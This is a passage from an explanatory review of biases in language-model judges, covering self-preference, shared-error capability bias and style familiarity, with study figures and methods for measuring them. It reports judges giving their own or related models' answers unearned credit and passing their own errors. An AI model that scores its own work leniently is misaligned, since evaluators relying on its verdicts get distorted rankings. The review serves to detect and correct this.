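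They report that stronger models often had larger biases. The method could explain some of this. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer, more than twice the gap within which two answers count as equal. Because the scores are this noisy, when a strong model's answer and a weak model's answer get the same score, the strong model's is still better on average. Unless the baseline pairs have a similar gap in strength, the method will count some deserved preference as bias, mostly in the strongest judges.

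### Gold labels

Other judges may share a mistake or a taste, so the next step up in cost is to find out which answers are really better. For mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, a program can do this. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had 11 judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compare their own answers with those of seven other models. They looked at questions on which exactly one of the two answers was right and calculated two figures:

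legitimate self-preference = votes for its own right answers / all votes for its own answers

harmful self-preference = votes for its own wrong answers / all cases where its own answer was wrong and the other right

On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, Qwen 2.5 72B scored 97.3% on the first figure and 86.2% on the second. It was nearly always right when it voted for itself, but it also usually voted for itself when it was wrong and its rival was right. Both figures can be high because such cases were rare. Their rarity also makes the 86.2% less reliable, because it is an average that gives all seven rivals equal weight, and the judge scored 100% against the five rivals with the fewest such cases.

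Even with a large sample, harmful self-preference would not prove favouritism, because a judge that rates a wrong answer as correct will choose it no matter which model wrote it.

Open-ended questions need labels from people or from other models. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used the combined verdict of GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the gold label and defined

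DBG score = win rate the judge gives its own answers − win rate the gold labels give them

In one comparison between Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen gave itself 52.3% of the wins and Llama gave Qwen 50.0%, which would suggest that Qwen slightly favours itself. Under the gold labels, Qwen won 54.5%, so by the DBG score ("difference between the biased judge and the gold judge") it underrated itself by 2.2 points. Gaps this small mean little on 500 questions, but the example shows that comparing a judge with another judge and comparing it with gold labels can lead to opposite conclusions about the same verdicts.

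The labels are imperfect. On 100 questions with human verdicts, the three models agreed with people 74% of the time, although the overall win rates were close (66% against 63%). The score understates the judge's bias if the labelling models share its taste, and overstates that bias if they have the opposite taste.

An incompetent judge can also get a high DBG score without being biased. A judge that picks at random gives itself half the wins, so if it deserves only 8% of them, its DBG score is 42%. The largest reported score is close to this, at 41.7%, and comes from Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a tiny model compared with Llama 3.1 70B.

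Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, went to the expense of human scores. Three trained annotators rated each of 5,364 answers from nine models on up to six qualities, such as completeness and faithfulness, and the same nine models judged them too. A regression then divided each judge's score into parts:

judge's score = judge's usual leniency + slope × human score + own-answer bonus + family bonus + error

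The full equation also adjusts for which quality the judge was scoring. Suppose the slope is 0.8, the own-answer bonus is 0.25, and the judge's leniency is zero. An answer that people score at 0.5 will then get 0.4 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it. The leniency term matters because a generous judge overrates every model's answers, including its own, and in a plain comparison with human scores that would look like self-preference.

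Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers a bonus, two older Claude models gave almost none, and Llama 3 8B penalised its own answers, especially on faithfulness. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The bonuses were small, but so were the score differences between candidates. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 0.02 apart, which is about the size of the bias.

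The regression assumes that judges and people value things like length and style equally. If a judge likes bullet points more than people do and also writes more of them, the difference ends up in its bonus. Noisy human scores also make the regression correct too little for quality, so a model whose answers really are better seems to favour itself. The annotators' agreement was low after correction for chance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.28, where 1 is perfect). Still, the pattern held when the researchers controlled for length and when they replaced the human scores with those of judges from an unrelated model family.

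### Another model's equally wrong answer

Gold labels show when a vote was wrong. To tell whether authorship affected the vote, the evaluator also needs to know how the judge treats another author's bad answer to the same question.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, start by splitting the judge's total error in two. Let a be the share of comparisons that the judge's answers deserve to win, u its average vote for its own answer when that answer should lose, and v its average vote when it should win. A vote here is the probability that the judge gives to choosing that answer. Then

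bias = (1 − a) × u − a × (1 − v)

A judge's bias towards its own outputs is the unearned credit it gives itself minus the merit it fails to recognise. Suppose a judge deserves to win 60 out of 100 comparisons. On the 40 it should lose, it gives itself an average vote of 40%, which is 16 points of unearned credit. On the 60 it should win, it gives itself an average vote of 90%, which misses 6 points of merit. It therefore reports a win rate of 70%, a bias of +10 points. The DBG score estimates this net bias, so a score of zero may mean only that the two errors cancel.

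Favouritism would show up in the unearned credit. For every question on which the judge's answer loses to some opponent, Roytburg and colleagues find another model whose answer also loses to that opponent. They put both matches before the same judge and compute what they call the evaluator quality baseline:

excess = vote for its own losing answer − vote for the other model's losing answer

They applied this to the methods of four earlier studies, including both Chen papers. Some of the results:

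| Test and judge | Losing answers | Vote for its own | Vote for another model's | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (general requests), Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 1,476 | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| AlpacaEval, Qwen 2.5 7B | 2,261 | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 |
| AlpacaEval, Gemma 2 9B | 324 | 43.5% | 20.6% | 22.9 |
| MATH500, Llama 3.1 70B | 73 | 28.3% | 30.4% | −2.1 |
| MATH500, Qwen 2.5 72B | 20 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
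| MMLU (general knowledge), Llama 3.3 70B | 58 | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| XSUM (news summaries), GPT-4 | 104 | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

The first row shows that the tiny Qwen model with the record DBG score was guessing, since it votes for any losing answer half the time. Qwen 2.5 7B is nearly as indiscriminate, because 32.7 points of its 37.6% are general judge error and 4.9 are own-kind error. Gemma 2 9B has a similar figure, but more than half of it is own-kind error.

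The main figure in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, 89.6%, needs care because descriptions of it conflict. According to the abstract, 51% of the earlier examples remain statistically significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass". The introduction states nearly the opposite, that uncertain judging accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference. According to the lay summary on the conference website, the signature of true self-preference is absent from 89.6% of reported instances.

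The main table supports the introduction. The fall from 37.6 to 4.9 points is a reduction of 87%, and the average over the 50 rows outside the two news-summary tests is 89.6%. The lay summary can't be right, since 28 of the table's 54 rows still show a statistically significant excess. The average also doesn't mean that nine tenths of the problem is harmless, because it gives a row with 20 questions the same weight as one with 2,261 and includes reductions of more than 100%, which occur when a judge prefers the other model's answer. All 37.6 points inflate Qwen 2.5 7B's reported win rate, whatever their cause, but only the remaining 4.9 matter when that judge ranks itself against other models.

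"Equally wrong" is also only approximate, because two answers can both lose to the same opponent even when one is much better than the other. This may explain the odd result for GPT-4. The substitute summaries came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and another 405B model, and GPT-4 may have preferred them because they were better than its own.

The opposite problem is that a judge usually accepts its own wrong answer as correct but may detect the error in another model's wrong answer. The excess then reflects shared error, the subject of the next section, rather than whose text it is. Roytburg and colleagues checked this on the mathematics, knowledge and programming tests by keeping only substitutes with the same wrong answer as the judge. Three capable judges still preferred their own version of an error to another model's version of the same error, with an average excess of 13.5 points for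 Llama 3.3 70B, 11.8 for Qwen 2.5 32B and 7.9 for Qwen 2.5 72B. For the other eight judges, the average excess was zero or below.

The baseline also casts doubt on a popular remedy, having the judge reason before its verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that harmful self-preference fell with reasoning, for instance from 56.9% to 19.3% for Qwen 2.5 7B on MATH500. Roytburg and colleagues got mixed results when they compared judges against the baseline. For the same judge and test, the excess over the baseline was higher with reasoning (18.9 points) than without (9.4). The second figure comes from only 29 questions, so the increase may not be real, but there is no sign here that reasoning removes favouritism.

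### Do yes-or-no rubrics remove the effect?

A judge that has to decide whether an answer contains a comma has less room for favouritism than one that has to say which answer is better. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges on lists of yes-or-no criteria. Their measure is a ratio:

ratio = share of its own failed criteria that the judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failed criteria that it passes

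A value of 1 means no self-preference. On IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, 11 of the 12 judges had values above 1. Most were only slightly above, and the result was statistically significant for only two judges. In other formats tested on the same prompts, self-preference was clearly worse when the judges compared two answers side by side, and about the same when they gave each answer a single overall score.

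The results were more extreme on LiveCodeBench, a programming test where each criterion was a unit test that the code had to pass. GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, but it was also 97% accurate, so the denominator, the rate at which it wrongly passed other models' failures, is probably tiny. A judge that wrongly passes 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' failures has a ratio of 20. So does a judge with rates of 1% and 0.05%, but its bias hardly matters in practice.

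A strong model's failures may also be harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how well all 12 judges had assessed them. Among the answers that were hardest to judge, GPT-5's ratio was still 14, while that of OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120B fell from 6 to 1.1. Difficulty could explain much of GPT-oss-120B's ratio but little of GPT-5's. The criteria are objective, but they are not easy to check by reading. A judge that can't run the code has to work out what it would do, and a judge that wrote the code could easily repeat the mistake it made when writing it.

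HealthBench, where some criteria concern matters such as tone, had no gold labels, so Pombal and colleagues used a majority vote of five large judges from different families instead. Compared with that vote, and after adjusting for each judge's usual leniency, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 extra points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9. The Llama judges showed no such preference. The effect was greater for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for criteria about accuracy.

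Yes-or-no criteria are therefore worth using, mainly because they avoid side-by-side comparison, but they don't remove self-preference. The medical study's rubric made no difference because it only added scores out of 5 to a ranking in which the judge still saw its own answer beside other models' answers.

### Favouritism or poor judging?

Much of the apparent disagreement between the studies arises because their percentages have different denominators. Roytburg and colleagues attribute about nine tenths of measured self-preference to poor judging on questions that the judge got wrong, while the medical study finds favouritism in all eight of its judges. But Roytburg and colleagues start from every vote for a losing answer, most of which should not have been called self-preference. After they subtract the share due to poor judging, 4.9 points remain for one judge and 22.9 for another, which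 is of the same order as the 6.7 points in *Who Judges Matters*.

The choice of judges explains some of the rest. Many of the judges in the Roytburg table are small open models from 2024, which guess a lot. For the three judges with 70 billion parameters or more, the excess on the mathematics, knowledge and programming tests was positive and significant in seven of nine cases, ranging from 6.5 to 23.3 points. An average dominated by weaker judges is therefore a poor guide to how GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 judges.

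The questions differ as well. A mathematics problem has one right answer, so a judge that can identify it has little reason to rely on preference. Eight competent replies to a clinical question may all be acceptable, in which case the judge's preferences decide the order. Roytburg and colleagues found the same tendency in their data, where the baseline removed 89% of the apparent effect on mathematics and code, 79% on general requests and 68% on questions about truthfulness.

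Finally, the designs control for different things. Comparing judges on the same answer controls for the quality of the answer but not for any differences between the judges, including what they know and how often they guess, so it tends to show more bias when judges vary in competence. Comparing one judge's votes on two wrong answers controls for the judge's general ability but not for any differences between the answers, so it shows less bias when the substitute answers are better than the judge's own.

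Poor judging is a good explanation for apparent favouritism in weak judges, and in any study that reports only how often a model voted for itself. It does not explain why GPT-5.6 Sol moved its own answers up three places from the middle of the ranking, or why Llama 3.3 70B preferred its own version of a shared mistake. When a capable judge sees its own answers next to a rival's, it is safer to assume some favouritism, but the amount varies too much between judges and tasks to rely on a figure from a published table.

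None of these studies tests 2026 models against gold labels, so an evaluator who needs a figure for a current judge has to measure it. One way to start without much labelling is to have the candidate's own judge and an unrelated judge assess the same answers, then have qualified people label a sample of the cases where the two disagree. If the people mostly agree with the candidate's own judge, it was probably right to prefer the candidate's answers.

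## Capability bias: errors the judge would make itself

Capability bias can raise or lower a candidate's score, depending on how often the candidate makes the same errors as the judge and how often it is right where the judge is wrong.

### What shared errors do to a score

The effect is easiest to calculate for a judge that passes only answers matching its own, so that its score is the share of questions on which both are right or both make the same mistake. The candidate's true accuracy is made up of the questions that both get right and the questions that only the candidate gets right. Subtracting the true accuracy from the judge's score leaves

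inflation = P(both wrong with the same answer) − P(candidate right, judge wrong)

The first term is credit the candidate has not earned, and the second is credit the judge withholds.

Suppose a judge model is 80% accurate and two candidate models are each 70% accurate, but only one of the candidates is related to the judge.

| Share of all questions | Relative | Stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 66% | 58% |
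| Candidate right, judge wrong | 4% | 12% |
| Candidate wrong, judge right | 14% | 22% |
| Both wrong | 16% | 8% |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 14.4% (90% of the 16%) | 4.8% (60% of the 8%) |
| Judge's score for the candidate | 80.4% | 62.8% |
| Inflation | +10.4 points | −7.2 points |

The judge scores the related model 17.6 points higher than the unrelated one, although the two are equally good. It passes 94% of the related model's right answers and fails only 52% of its wrong ones. For the unrelated model, the figures are 83% and 84%. Sensitivity and specificity measured on one model would therefore give the wrong correction for the other.

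A candidate that answered every question correctly would score 80%, because the judge would mark it wrong on the 20% of questions that the judge itself gets wrong. The judge's relative, with 30% of its answers wrong, would rank just above it. When a developer uses an older model to grade a newer one, the more the new model improves on the judge, the more of its correct answers the judge is likely to mark wrong.

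Both terms of the formula concern questions that the judge gets wrong, so a matching judge with 80% accuracy can't move any score by more than 20 points. That limit doesn't apply when the candidate's answer influences the judge, as it did with GPT-4 in the mathematics example from Zheng and colleagues.

### How often models make the same mistake

The first term depends on how often two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using multiple-choice results from 349 models on 12,032 questions from a HuggingFace leaderboard and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's HELM leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description, and labelled 450 pairings by hand for comparison.

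On HELM, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so random choices would match one third of the time. On the HuggingFace questions, most of which have ten options, the models matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. Some pairs matched far more often. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

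Unlike CAPA, this measure covers only joint errors, but it still rises with accuracy. In the HELM regression, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on joint errors about 13.5 percentage points more often than an average pair. Coming from the same company added 2.2 points. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, which lists many open models built on one another, the same increase in accuracy added 5 points, a shared company 6.6 and a shared architecture 7.6.

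Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the rise. When the key is wrong, two models that are both right count as making the same mistake, and such cases make up a larger share of an accurate model's apparent errors. Faulty human ratings would have a similar effect on the résumé data, where accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors. Tempting wrong options also raise agreement, but this agreement still matters for evaluation, because a judge that falls for the same option as the candidate will pass the wrong answer.

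Kim and colleagues then took the most accurate model from each company on HELM and used its answers as the key for marking the others. This applies the formula's matching judge to real data. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, often those from its own company the most, and it underrated more accurate models. Marking a leaderboard this way pulls candidates' scores towards the judge's own level, so the leaderboard is least useful for finding out whether a new model has surpassed the judge. The experiment doesn't show how a judge behaves when it reads a full answer, including the reasoning.

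### Have the judge answer first

To find out whether a judge's own errors affect its verdicts, an evaluator needs questions with gold labels and can proceed as follows:

1. Give the judge each question without any candidate's answer, and mark what it writes against the gold labels.
2. Have it grade the candidates' answers in the usual way.
3. Calculate its sensitivity and specificity separately for the questions it answered correctly and the questions it got wrong.
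4. Repeat the grading with a correct reference answer in the prompt, to check whether the second group is simply harder to grade.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *No Free Labels*. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a chat benchmark by Zheng and colleagues. Six models answered all 200 questions, human experts marked each response three times, and five of the six models then served as judges. The table shows how well each judge agreed with the experts when it marked one answer at a time. Agreement is measured by Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

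| Judge | Its own answer to the question | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | right | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | wrong | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | right | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | wrong | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | right | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Phi 4 | wrong | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | right | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
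| Qwen 2.5 7B | wrong | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | right | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | wrong | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, four of the five judges were nearly useless on questions they had answered incorrectly and much better on the rest. Difficulty alone doesn't explain this gap, because a human reference raised agreement on the incorrectly answered questions to at least 0.56. With that reference, GPT-4o did better on the questions it had got wrong than on those it had got right, although the margins of error are wide. Yi did poorly on both groups, as expected from a judge whose main problem is general error.

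GPT-4o scored only 0.46 as a judge even on questions it had answered correctly, so a model's accuracy at answering questions is at best an upper limit on how well it will judge other answers to them.

Krumdick and colleagues also had the judges choose between a right and a wrong answer. GPT-4o's agreement with the experts was 0.78 on questions it could answer and 0.30 on those it couldn't. When it had its own answer beside the pair as a reference, agreement rose to 0.86 on the first group and fell to 0.16 on the second. Making a judge commit to an answer first can therefore improve its verdicts on questions it can answer and worsen them on those it can't.

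On average, the judges also passed more of their own wrong answers than of other models'. The difference was particularly large when the judge had no reference or used its own answer as one, and a human reference reduced it.

An evaluator without gold labels can still run the first two steps and use the results to choose what people should label. Looking only at cases where two judges disagree is a good way to find favouritism, but it misses any error that both judges accept. The errors a judge shares with the candidate are among the answers that the judge passes and would have given itself. In the worked example, 18% of the relative's passed answers are wrong, so labelling 100 of them should turn up about 18 errors. Some failed answers need labels too, since 20% of the relative's and 32% of the stranger's are right.

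### Is checking easier than solving?

A judge only has to check a solution, which is often easier than solving the problem, so it may catch some errors it would make itself. *Variation in Verification* (2025) calls this "verification asymmetry" and suggests that evaluators may be using stronger judges than they need. If checking allowed the judge in the worked example to correct half of its own mistakes, in both directions, the relative would score 75.2% and the stranger 66.4%, and the false gap would shrink from 17.6 points to 8.8.

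*Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of very hard open-ended mathematics, provides some of the best evidence for the objection. Three models wrote solutions and then checked them step by step, and human annotators decided which steps were correct. The share of steps that a model judged correctly was consistently higher than the share it had written correctly.

However, this comparison is a weak test. A model that approved every step would judge correctly only the steps it had written correctly, so the share it judged correctly would equal the share it wrote correctly. Suppose a model writes 70% of the steps correctly and judges 80% of all steps correctly. If it raised no false alarms, it caught only one error in three. The result shows that the models did better than approving every step, but this comparison alone doesn't show how many errors they missed.

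Capability bias depends a good deal on the task. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models' ability to solve problems and their ability to check solutions were strongly correlated across tasks. Mathematics, Sudoku and 3SAT (a logic puzzle about satisfying many conditions at once) were easier to check than to solve. On other tasks, such as recalling facts, checking took essentially the same knowledge as answering.

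The objection is therefore right about answers that contain the means of checking them. For example, a judge can check a completed grid against the rules. But if a candidate writes that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1931 and the judge has learned the same wrong date, nothing in the sentence will help it find the mistake. Even in mathematics, a judge that checks well on average may still be bad at catching the errors it tends to make itself.

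### Plant known errors

Evaluators can measure that weakness directly by planting errors. In the simplest version, the evaluator alters correct answers so that each is definitely wrong, then gives the judge the original and altered versions in separate prompts. The share of altered answers that the judge fails is its specificity on those errors. The originals are necessary because a judge that fails everything would catch every planted error. Samples also need to be reasonably large, since a judge that catches 30 out of 30 planted errors could still miss about 10% of such errors.

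*GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, includes simple controls of this sort. For every case, the judges also grade its reference solution, another case's reference solution, and an answer that only repeats the facts. The first should get a high mark and the other two very low ones. If another case's solution gets a respectable mark, the judge is probably rewarding text for looking like a legal argument.

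Real errors are harder to spot. *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from AICET, a centre at the National University of Singapore, reports a test with 366 buggy Python programs. Fourteen models wrote feedback on the bugs, and the same models judged whether it was valid. Most of them reliably approved valid feedback but rarely rejected invalid feedback. A high Elo rating, which chatbot leaderboards calculate from head-to-head votes, didn't predict how well a model rejected invalid feedback.

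Neither test isolates the errors that the judge shares with the candidate. To do that, the evaluator can collect the judge's own wrong answers from the answer-first test and write three versions of each in the same prose: one correct, one with the judge's mistake, and one with a mistake the judge doesn't make. If a question asks for the final price after a price of 100 falls by 20% and then rises by 20%, the correct version would give 96, the one with the judge's mistake might give 100, and the third might give 104. Suppose the judge passes 60% of the answers with its own mistakes and 15% of those with the other mistakes. The 45-percentage-point difference measures capability bias, as long as an unrelated judge would find the two kinds of mistake about equally easy to spot. Roytburg and colleagues compared the same wrong answer from different authors. Here the prose is the same in every version,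 so a preference for familiar wording can't produce the difference.

Adding more judges can't replace this test, because they may share the error. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median of three language-model judges repeated 73 of a separate decision model's 84 confident errors.

### Missing information or missing ability

A judge may also accept an error because its prompt leaves out the evidence. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't allow an estimate. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also had the passages, it pointed out that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

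Kumar and colleagues measured the effect on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, where guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.565 and 0.587 when given only the claim, and between 0.775 and 0.795 when also given the document. The weakest judge with the document did far better than the most capable one without it.

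A judge that lacks information can be too strict rather than too lenient. When Gemini 2.5 Flash checked news summaries without seeing the article, it flagged 93% of the sentences that contained errors, but also 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% of the sentences that contained errors and 31% of the correct ones. The procedure probably made the judge stricter, since Kumar and colleagues asked it to list defects and counted any defect it named in at least one of three runs.

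A judge has to be given the right evidence, as a test of a current judge shows. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) used 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, with answers that a program can calculate from 45,441 device records. A typical question asks for the median performance of a group of devices. Six systems, all running Qwen3 14B, produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were right. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the answers under three conditions.

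| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | Agreement with the calculated answers | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Accuracy it reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.9% | 11.1% | 30.7% | 23.0% |
| The retrieved passages and any database queries | 86.1% | 8.9% | 33.2% | 20.8% |
| The correct answer and the permitted margin | 99.4% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 20.1% |

Agreement was 84.9%, only 5.3 points above the 79.6% a judge would have reached by giving every answer a failing grade. The passages barely helped, because the judge had at most eight per question, too few to calculate a median over hundreds of devices.

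With the passages, the judge's estimate was 20.8% and the true figure was 20.4%, but only because the wrong answers it passed nearly offset the right answers it rejected. These mistakes don't cancel out for every system. One of the six systems could query the database and was right 52.6% of the time. Given only the question and answer, the judge passed 46.6% of that system's errors and scored it at 66.4%. Given the queries and their results too, the judge caught mistakes such as calculating a mean where the question asked for a median, but it still passed 26.0% of the errors.

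Han and colleagues used Qwen3 14B both to write answers and to judge them. Without an answer key, it marked 45.7% of all wrong answers as correct, and 67.9% of those from the system that answered from memory without retrieval. It ranked that system first, although only 4.2% of the system's answers were right. This could be capability bias, since the judge and candidate share the same memory. But the smaller Qwen3 8B marked 91.3% of the same system's errors as correct, and the experiment included no candidates from another model family, so weak judging may be the whole explanation.

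An evaluator can find out whether a judge erred because it lacked information or ability by rerunning it in stages on outputs with gold labels. The first rerun adds the material that the candidate had to respect, such as the source article or the system prompt. If that material contains the necessary evidence and a wrong verdict becomes right, the judge lacked information. The second rerun also adds the correct answer with its working. If the verdict becomes right only then, the judge probably lacked the ability to work out the answer itself. A verdict that is still wrong suggests that the judge misread the material or failed to follow the answer key. Missing information is usually easier to fix than lack of ability, because the evaluator can add it to the prompt. Using a second judge with the same prompt won't supply the missing evidence, even if a different company made that judge.

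### When a reference answer helps

An evaluator who has a reference answer for each question, but no gold labels for the outputs, can run the judge with and without the references and list the verdicts that change. A pass that becomes a fail when the references are added is probably an error that the judge couldn't detect alone, and a fail that becomes a pass is probably a right answer that it had marked down. People then check a sample of the changes. Counting the changes in each direction separately is important because they can cancel in the total, as they nearly did for Han and colleagues.

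Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, ran this comparison in three languages after testing the judges' knowledge of the task. Without a reference, the judges tended to give credit to wrong answers. Adding a reference reversed 85% of the verdicts in the most extreme case, and on a subset with human labels, the changes generally brought the verdicts closer to the human ones. Some of the generosity may be leniency towards plausible answers, which a judge can show even when it could give the right answer itself. Kranti and Vajjala recommend calibrating a judge on a sample with references before using it without them.

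A reference answer can make up for what a judge doesn't know. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), models with a reference gave accurate verdicts even on questions they had answered wrongly themselves, and showed no significant preference for their own outputs. But the reference must be correct. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 reference answers GPT-4 had written for their MT-Bench questions were wrong or had faulty reasoning. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the five judges' overall agreement with experts was 0.69 with a human reference, 0.61 with a GPT-4o reference that people had checked, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a subtly wrong one. People can therefore save time by checking references that a model has written, but an unchecked reference from the judge or a closely related model reintroduces the errors the evaluator wanted to remove.

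A reference can also mislead a judge when many answers are acceptable. On the news summaries, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a human-written summary of the same article as a reference. Adding it to the article lowered balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618. With the reference alone, balanced accuracy was 0.552, slightly below the 0.565 the judge reached with neither. The judge seems to have treated correct sentences as errors when the reference left out the facts they stated. On questions with a single correct answer, a reference answer raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919, while the source text raised it to 0.852. The summary result comes from one collection of articles and one judge, although it held up in three runs.

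Judges don't always follow the reference they are given. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct references with false ones and scored 13 judges on whether they still graded by the reference. When a random answer of the same type replaced the reference on science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, mostly because it rejected answers that matched the new reference. Firmer instructions reduced the drop from 48.7 points to 34.1, while step-by-step reasoning increased it to 66.2. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets.

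The older judges' behaviour is less alarming than it sounds, because many of the false references were absurd. One was the name of someone who had never played football, for a question about a goalkeeper. The danger with capability bias is that a judge might override a correct reference because it has learned a wrong answer. Lee and colleagues came close to testing this. They took questions on which the judge's own answer differed from the reference and replaced the reference with the judge's answer. Accuracy was about the same with either reference, which suggests that judges fairly readily follow a correct reference when their own answer is wrong, perhaps because they are less certain of those answers. An evaluator can check this by looking at the judge's verdicts on questions it got wrong in the answer-first test.

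### When a system acts on the verdicts

A judge's wrong verdict distorts a score, and it can also damage the output if a system revises its work in response. Kumar and colleagues tested this on IFEval, whose constraints a program can check. Two models wrote 1,080 responses, a judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash) reported defects, and the models then revised their own responses.

| Feedback before the revision | Constraints met afterwards |
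|---|---|
| Judge saw only the response | 70% |
| No report, only an instruction to revise | 87% |
| Judge saw the response and the instructions | 88% |
| Exact list of failed constraints from the program | 90% |

The responses had met 84% of the constraints before any revision. After reports from the judge that saw only the response, the models fixed 90 constraints and broke 331. With no report, they fixed 98 and broke 56. The harm therefore came from edits prompted by false complaints. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of constraints met fell over three rounds from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

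Hiding the whole task from a judge is unusual, so Kumar and colleagues also tried a more realistic setup where the judge saw the user's request but not the constraints, as if these were in a hidden system prompt. Revision using the judge's report still lowered the share of constraints met by 8 points, while revision without a report had raised it by 5.9 points on the same responses. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, also made results worse when it saw only the response.

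The effect depends on the task. On factual questions, accuracy fell from 77% to 73% after feedback from a judge without the source text, and to 74% after an instruction to revise with no feedback. That one-point difference is too small to matter. On arithmetic problems, the instruction alone lowered accuracy the most, from 88% to 69%. Only 32 of the 81 predictions that Kumar and colleagues tested from their broader theory of what a judge needs met the thresholds they had set. The losses on IFEval don't depend on that theory.

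In these tests, a program or the benchmark's known answers determined whether each revision had helped. Many products instead use the same model, or a closely related one, both to criticise a draft and to score the revision. If that model marks a correct sentence as an error, it will then give the revision a higher score for changing it.

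## Style bias: prose that reads like the judge's own

Two answers can make the same claims and still get different scores because one reads like the judge's own writing. Researchers have proposed two explanations. The judge may favour its own text because it recognises it, or it may favour any text it finds highly probable, which usually includes its own. Disguising the author should remove the bias if recognition causes it. If high probability is the cause, every candidate that writes like the judge benefits, including a small model trained on the judge's output.

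### Recognition

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed the recognition explanation in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on pairs of news summaries, one written by the model being tested and the other by another model or a person. They asked the model in one prompt which summary it had written, and in a separate prompt which was better. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it was shown a single summary, it nearly always denied having written it, even when it had.

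Panickssery and colleagues then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Both passed 90% accuracy after training on examples from 500 articles. A model's preference for its own summaries rose roughly linearly with its ability to recognise them. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, followed the same trend.

They did not claim to have proved causation, and there is another possible explanation. Both questions show two summaries, and the answer to each is "1" or "2", so a model trained to give the number of its own summary may keep doing so when the question is about quality. The experiment also lacked human verdicts on which summary was better. Roytburg and colleagues later reran it with verdicts from GPT-5, using a prompt they had first tuned with a small human check.

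### Familiarity

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed familiarity instead, and measured it by perplexity. A language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the text before it. Perplexity summarises these probabilities over the whole text:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability per token)

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/2, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives every token a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4. Lower perplexity means the text is more familiar to the model.

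They first measured self-preference, using 33,000 conversations in which people had voted between two models' answers. Their formula comes from research on fair classifiers, where one standard is that qualified applicants from two groups should have the same chance of acceptance:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer, given that people preferred it) − P(judge picks the rival's answer, given that people preferred that)

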